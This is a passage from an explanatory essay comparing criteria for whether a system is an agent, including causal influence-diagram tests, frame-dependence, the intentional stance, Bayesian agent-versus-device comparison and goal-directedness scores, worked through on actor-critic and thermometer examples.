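Robustness to a set of changes is a much stronger property than being the product of an adaptive process. Suppose training produces a frozen system that always bets on the right. Its policy is optimal for the original environment, but an observer can infer from it only that q is at least one half. If someone starts moving the cheese, the engineers have to train the system again. Similarly, a thermostat's designers needed to know what the heater does, but the thermostat itself contains no information about what to do if the heater starts to cool. A robust system's policy contains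 the information for every change in the set, so it can adapt even with frozen weights. Kenton and colleagues' claim that a learned policy isn't an agent "in general" allows for such exceptions.

The theorems require good performance under changes to every variable in the environment, which few real systems could achieve, although Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer changes would still reveal part of the causal model. They also assume that the observer knows the system's utility, so they don't help to discover its goals. Finally, they cover only tasks in which the decision affects the utility directly, not through other variables in the environment. This includes the bet on the cheese but excludes the mouse's choice and the actor's action.

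Richens and Everitt expected that the last restriction could be removed, because it mainly simplifies the proofs. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper on this, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*. *General agents contain world models* (2025) reaches a related conclusion about agents that can pursue many goals, and derives algorithms for extracting a model of the environment from such an agent's policy. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) considers environments that are random and only partly observable.

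These results also bear on Carey's question of how accurate an ant's belief must be for agency. Under the conditions of Theorem 2, the required accuracy depends on how well the ant would cope with changes that it could detect but had never experienced. An ant that coped with nearly all of them would need a nearly correct causal model of its battles, while one with a fixed response might need no model. How much adaptation makes an ant a proper agent is a matter of definition.

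## Is agency in the system or in the choice of variables?

Even if everyone agreed how much adaptation an agent needs, whether a system counts as one would still depend on which variables the modeller includes. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this choice affects whether a variable is labelled a decision, a utility or a chance variable. If a model leaves out a utility but includes its direct causes, their algorithms label those causes as utilities. Similarly, they label the direct effects of an omitted decision as decisions.

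### Three models of a thermometer

The example has three variables in a chain, B → T → C. B is a designer's blueprint, T is the thermometer built from it, and C is whether the thermometer reads correctly.

One modeller includes all three variables, the blueprint B, the thermometer T and correctness C. The designer would draw a different blueprint if builders read blueprints by another convention, so there is an arrow ~T → ~B. The designer would also draw a different one if people measured temperature on another scale, so there is an arrow ~C → ~B. Only ~C → ~B is terminal, because the designer would have no reason to care how builders read blueprints if correctness no longer depended on the thermometer.

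Another modeller leaves out the blueprint. A change of scale still leads to a different thermometer, but the arrow now runs from ~C to ~T and is terminal. This doesn't contradict the first model, because ~T means something different in each. In the first model, ~T is how a blueprint determines a thermometer, while in the second it is how likely each kind of thermometer is, which includes the effect of the designer's choice.

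A third modeller leaves correctness out of the model. The designer still adapts to the builders' convention, but T no longer has any effects to cut off, so the edge ~T → ~B becomes terminal.

| Variables in the model | Blueprint | Thermometer | Correct reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, T and C | Decision | Chance | Utility |
| T and C | Left out | Decision | Utility |
| B and T | Decision | Utility | Left out |

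The thermometer gets all three labels, and Kenton and colleagues consider each reasonable in its context. All three models contain one agent, so the example shows that a variable's label can change, but not that an agent can disappear.

### Advice on choosing variables

The algorithms don't choose the variables, so Kenton and colleagues offer some advice:

- A variable should represent something the modeller cares about, either as a means of influence or as valuable in itself.
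- It should be clear how to measure the variable and its mechanism, and how to intervene on each.
- The variable's values should cover every possible outcome, and no two of them should be able to occur together.
- Variables should be logically independent, so that no value of one rules out a value of another.

They also advise modellers to decide early whether a variable is object-level or a mechanism. Langlois and Everitt had caused confusion by drawing a policy as if it were an object-level variable.

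The actor-critic model seems to break the rule about logical independence, because Y is by definition the entry in Q for the action taken. The model satisfies the rule if Y is instead the rating signal that reaches the actor, since someone could tamper with that signal. (This check is not in the paper.) Roman Leventov thought the rule was too strict. He argued that a reasoner with limited resources may predict better with a model that contains some logical inconsistency.

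### Coarser models of the actor and the critic

In the forum discussion, Zachary Kenton suggested coarse-graining the model, or reducing its number of variables, when the experiments would be impractical. He had no results on this, but he expected coarse-graining to preserve the presence of agency, though perhaps not the number of agents or the labels. The paper, however, warns that coarse-graining may affect whether the algorithms find any agents at all.

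The running example can test his conjecture. The table shows what the two algorithms return for different sets of variables, assuming that the critic is accurate about both actions. (Kenton and colleagues published the first two rows, but not the others.)

| Variables in the model | Decisions | Utilities | Number of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, S, R, Q, Y, W | A, Q | Y, W | 2 |
| A, S, R | A | R | 1 |
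| A, S | A | S | 1 |
| S, R | S | R | 1 |
| A, Q | None | None | 0 |

The model with only S and R resembles the thermometer without its blueprint. The state's mechanism, ~S, is the overall probability of state 1, which is 0.6 while the actor takes action 1. If the experimenter rewards state 0 instead, the critic's estimates become (0.9, 0.4), the actor switches to action 0, and the probability of state 1 falls to 0.1. The state's mechanism has adapted to the change in the reward's mechanism, so the algorithms label the state a decision.

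The conjecture holds for the first four rows and fails for the last. When the model contains only A and Q, the actor still responds to the critic, but the model includes no effects of the action for the experimenter to cut off. The response persists, so the arrow ~Q → ~A fails the second condition for a terminal edge. Kenton's conjecture therefore needs the paper's condition for finding decisions, which is that the model includes the agent's utility or something on the path to it.

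### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, draw a more general conclusion. They argue that nobody can determine whether a system has agency without first choosing a reference frame. On the definition they use, a system with agency has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that each of these properties depends on an arbitrary choice:

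- A person using a stick can count as one system with the stick or as separate from it. Similarly, an observer can draw the boundary of a learning algorithm around its whole neural network or only around the last few layers, and the optimal policy may differ between the two.
- The source of an action depends on the causal variables in the model. For this point, Abel and colleagues rely on Kenton and colleagues.
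- Any system with outputs fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal of doing exactly that, and a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour.
- A policy that maps states to actions is adaptive in the sense that its output changes with its input, but the mapping itself never changes.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical. They don't define frames formally or say how to choose one. They claim that some systems have two plausible sets of variables, only one of which reveals an agent, but they give no worked example. The model with only A and Q would be an example if a modeller had a good reason to leave out everything the action affects.

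The argument shows that each property requires a choice, but not that all choices are equally good. Its point about goals is also weaker against a definition that uses interventions. When the experimenter reverses the sign of Y, the actor switches actions. An actor with a constant reward could also switch, but it would have no reason to, and it would not switch if it broke ties consistently.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) rejects frame-dependence because it would make agency depend on the observer's perspective instead of being an objective feature of the system. The paper proposes three ordered classes of information processing and attributes genuine agency only to systems capable of the highest. But this account also requires a boundary, because it refers to a sensory mechanism that links the environment to the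 system's internal states.

### What an experiment can settle

A result can depend on the choice of frame and still be objective once the frame is fixed. A train passenger's speed depends on whether we measure it against the train or the ground, but once we choose, a measurement can show that a claim about the speed is wrong. Likewise, once a modeller has listed the six variables of the actor-critic system, the claim that the actor is an agent with utility Y predicts that it will switch actions when Y changes sign. A learning actor does switch, but a device that copies the critic's preferred action doesn't.

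Models with different variables can also make the same prediction about an experiment. Both thermometer models that include C predict that a change of scale will lead to a different thermometer. Models with different variables differ in which experiments they can represent. For example, only a model that includes the critic can represent tampering with it.

Leventov doubted that the definition makes an empirical claim. He argued that Kenton and colleagues switch between simulations and the real world without saying so. In a simulation, someone has specified every mechanism and can change it. In the real world, he thought, mechanism variables are better understood as beliefs held by the modeller or by the mouse. The arrows should then run from object-level variables to mechanisms, because the mouse learns about the ice and the cheese by observing them.

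Everitt replied that he didn't claim to have an algorithm for listing every agent in an environment. He thought influence diagrams were mainly valuable for making informal philosophical arguments precise. Leventov's distinction also supports the causal reading for reinforcement learning in a simulator. Changing the simulator's transition probabilities and retraining affects the actor, whereas changing ~S would not if it were only a modeller's belief.

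Leventov also found the word "agent" too loaded, and suggested "consequentialist" for what the definition identifies. That would remove some of the disagreement, since other criteria for agency concern different properties of the same system.

### The intentional stance

According to Dennett, we take the intentional stance towards a system when we predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, rather than from physical laws or from how the system is designed to work. Kenton and colleagues say their definition may be read as an alternative to the intentional stance or an elaboration of it.

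Dennett's criterion is usefulness, and it favours treating the actor and the critic as one agent. (The published papers do not include this application or those of the other rival criteria below.) An observer can predict what the pair will do after the environment changes by knowing only which action now earns more reward. For the actor alone, "it wants a high rating" is hardly simpler than "it takes the action with the higher rating". Similarly, for the critic alone, "it wants to be accurate" is hardly simpler than "it reports the average reward". However, if the system is stuck on action 0, treating the pair as a reward-seeker gives the wrong prediction, and the observer needs to know how the parts work.

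### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's idea into a calculation. They describe a system either as a device, which maps inputs to outputs, or as an agent, which pursues a goal with occasional mistakes. Each description assigns a probability to the observed behaviour, averaged over many possible devices or goals. If the two descriptions start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

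P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

The test used paths through a simulated maze with four coloured balloons. Each path can be described as the behaviour of a device, which reacts to its last move and the cell in front of it, or of an agent, which tries to reach one of the balloons. The table gives the negative logarithm of the probability that each description assigns to a path, so a lower number means a better fit.

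| Path | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon that is 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then changes to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

The gap of 6.85 for the direct path corresponds to odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The path that changes balloons counts as an agent's only because the researchers allowed for changes of goal. Without that allowance, the figure for the agent description rises to 92.14, and the device description fits better.

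Kenton and colleagues find two faults in this approach. If a system has only a few possible behaviours, a goal can't make the description much shorter. The approach is also based only on what the system actually does, so it may classify a rock as an agent because the rock happens to block a pipe perfectly.

The actor illustrates both faults. Suppose an observer watches it for n runs, and it takes action 1 in k of them. Using the formulas of Orseau and colleagues, with high reward and low reward as the possible goals, the device and agent descriptions both give this sequence a probability of

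1 / [(n + 1) × C(n, k)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The probability that the actor is an agent therefore stays at exactly one half, however long the observer watches.

If the record includes an intervention, the two descriptions no longer fit equally well. Suppose the observer sees ten runs in which action 1 is better, then ten in which action 0 is better, with time to learn in between. If the actor takes the better action every time, the agent description fits 184,756 times better than the description of a device unaffected by the change. If the actor was frozen after the first ten runs and took action 1 throughout, the device description fits better by the same factor. The Bayesian comparison then agrees with the terminal-edge test about both actors, so the problem lies partly in the kind of data the observer collects.

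The two approaches can still classify frozen policies differently. Orseau and colleagues note that AlphaGo's policy network is purely reactive, since it plays Go without searching ahead. They think people may nonetheless be strongly inclined to take the intentional stance toward it, because "it wants to win" is a much shorter description than a list of its weights. But a trained network with frozen weights is generally not an agent under the causal definition.

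### A measure of goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett but replace the yes-or-no answer with a score. A variable is goal-directed towards a utility to the extent that the hypothesis that it optimises that utility predicts its behaviour. To calculate the score, they take every level of expected utility that the system could reach and find the most random policy at each level. They then choose the policy that best predicts the system and compare it with uniformly random choice:

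score = average of [log(probability under the best-fitting policy) − log(1 / number of options)].

Suppose a mouse can see which side the cheese is on and goes towards it with probability 0.8. The best-fitting policy has an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options.

MacDermott and colleagues list several advantages over the terminal-edge test, although two of the four, Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt, are also authors of that test. Their measure is graded and easier to compute, and nobody has to label variables as mechanisms. They object that the same mouse can be modelled with or without mechanism variables, and that the earlier algorithm finds an agent only in the model that has them. (Strictly, Algorithm 1 would reject the other model as invalid instead of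 finding no agent.)

Their measure depends on the chosen variables in a different way, as they acknowledge. Every deterministic policy gets the maximum score when measured on its own actions, so scoring a language model on the text it outputs would reveal little.

The same difficulty affects the actor. If it always takes action 1, its goal-directedness score is 0.69 towards its rating Y, the state, the reward and the critic's accuracy. Action 1 makes the critic less accurate than action 0 would, but the measure treats consistently minimising a utility as equivalent to maximising it. MacDermott and colleagues mention a signed version, which would give −0.69 for the critic's accuracy. Neither version distinguishes an actor pursuing the rating from one pursuing the reward.

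The critic scores zero towards the reward because its estimates don't affect the reward within a run. Its score towards accuracy depends on how finely the modeller divides the estimates. If it can choose among 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 for action 1, and always chooses 0.6, it scores 2.40. With only two possible estimates, it could score at most 0.69. The actor and critic together score 0.69 towards the reward, all of it from the actor.

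MacDermott and colleagues measured the goal-directedness of agents that sometimes acted at random in a simulated grid with a cliff. The score for goal-directedness towards the environment's reward fell from 2.4 when 10% of actions were random to 0.20 when 50% were. Such a score should fall as actions become more random, but it describes behaviour only in the situations observed. They suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might distinguish true goals from ones that merely fit the data.

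### Objections to measuring goals

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no such score can be objective, because it measures only how well a formal model fits a system. The paper criticizes MacDermott and colleagues' measure and influence diagrams generally, but doesn't discuss the terminal-edge test.

One argument concerns how specific a goal is. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or simply not to be hungry. Similarly, the actor-critic system could be pursuing state 1 or the reward, because the two always occur together in the running example. An experimenter can separate them by rewarding state 0 instead. The retrained system then takes action 0, so it was not pursuing state 1 for its own sake. Such tests work only for distinctions that the variables can express, and the number of possible distinctions is unlimited.

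Another argument is that influence diagrams assume a single agent whose utility doesn't depend on other agents' decisions. When two mice compete for the same cheese, each has to reason about the other's reasoning, and the computation needed to find an equilibrium grows exponentially. Game graphs allow several agents, and the terminal-edge test doesn't require calculating an equilibrium, but the test is still demanding enough to limit which systems researchers can apply it to in practice.

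Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that a good measure must separate having a goal from being able to achieve it. They describe one attempt, *Evaluating the goal-directedness of large language models* (Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues, 2025), which estimates a model's capabilities in controlled settings and calculates the best behaviour possible with them. Comparing this with actual behaviour shows the model's tendency to use its capabilities for a task.

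For a system stuck on action 0, the result would depend on what counts as a capability. If being able to take action 1 is enough, the actor is failing to use a capability that would earn it 0.6 instead of 0.1. If the capability must include knowing what action 1 is worth, the system lacks it and is doing the best it can. A critic that estimates 0.1 for action 0 is already as accurate as it can be about the action taken.

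Rajcic and Søgaard still accept these measures as useful heuristics if researchers state the assumptions behind them and apply them in suitable settings. For safety testing, they recommend observing systems in realistic simulations with several agents.

### Verdicts on the actor, the critic and the pair

The table compares the criteria, assuming an accurate critic except in entries about a stuck system. The verdicts in the first two rows are published, and the rest come from the applications worked out above.

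| Criterion | Actor | Critic | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-edge test | Agent with utility Y | Agent with utility W | One agent in the model with A, S and R |
| Leventov's diagram | Makes the single agent's decision | Part of the mechanism behind that decision | One agent |
| Intentional stance | Borderline | Borderline | Agent |
| Agent or device | Undecided, or agent if the record includes a change in the environment | Borderline | Same as the actor |
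| Goal-directedness score | 0.69 towards both rating and reward | Up to 2.40 towards accuracy, 0 towards reward | 0.69 towards reward |
| Goal-directedness given capabilities | If stuck, depends on what counts as a capability | High towards accuracy | If stuck, same as the actor |

Leventov based his diagram on the one-step algorithm in Sutton and Barto's textbook, in which the actor learns directly from the reward as well as from the critic's estimates. Kenton and colleagues' actor learns only from the critic's estimates, so Leventov's verdict doesn't conflict with their finding of two agents.

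Corrupting the critic's estimates, as in the earlier example, tests whether the learning system is better described as an actor seeking a high rating or as an actor and critic together seeking reward. In Kenton and colleagues' model, the actor follows the false estimates and takes the worse action, so describing the pair as one agent fails under this intervention.
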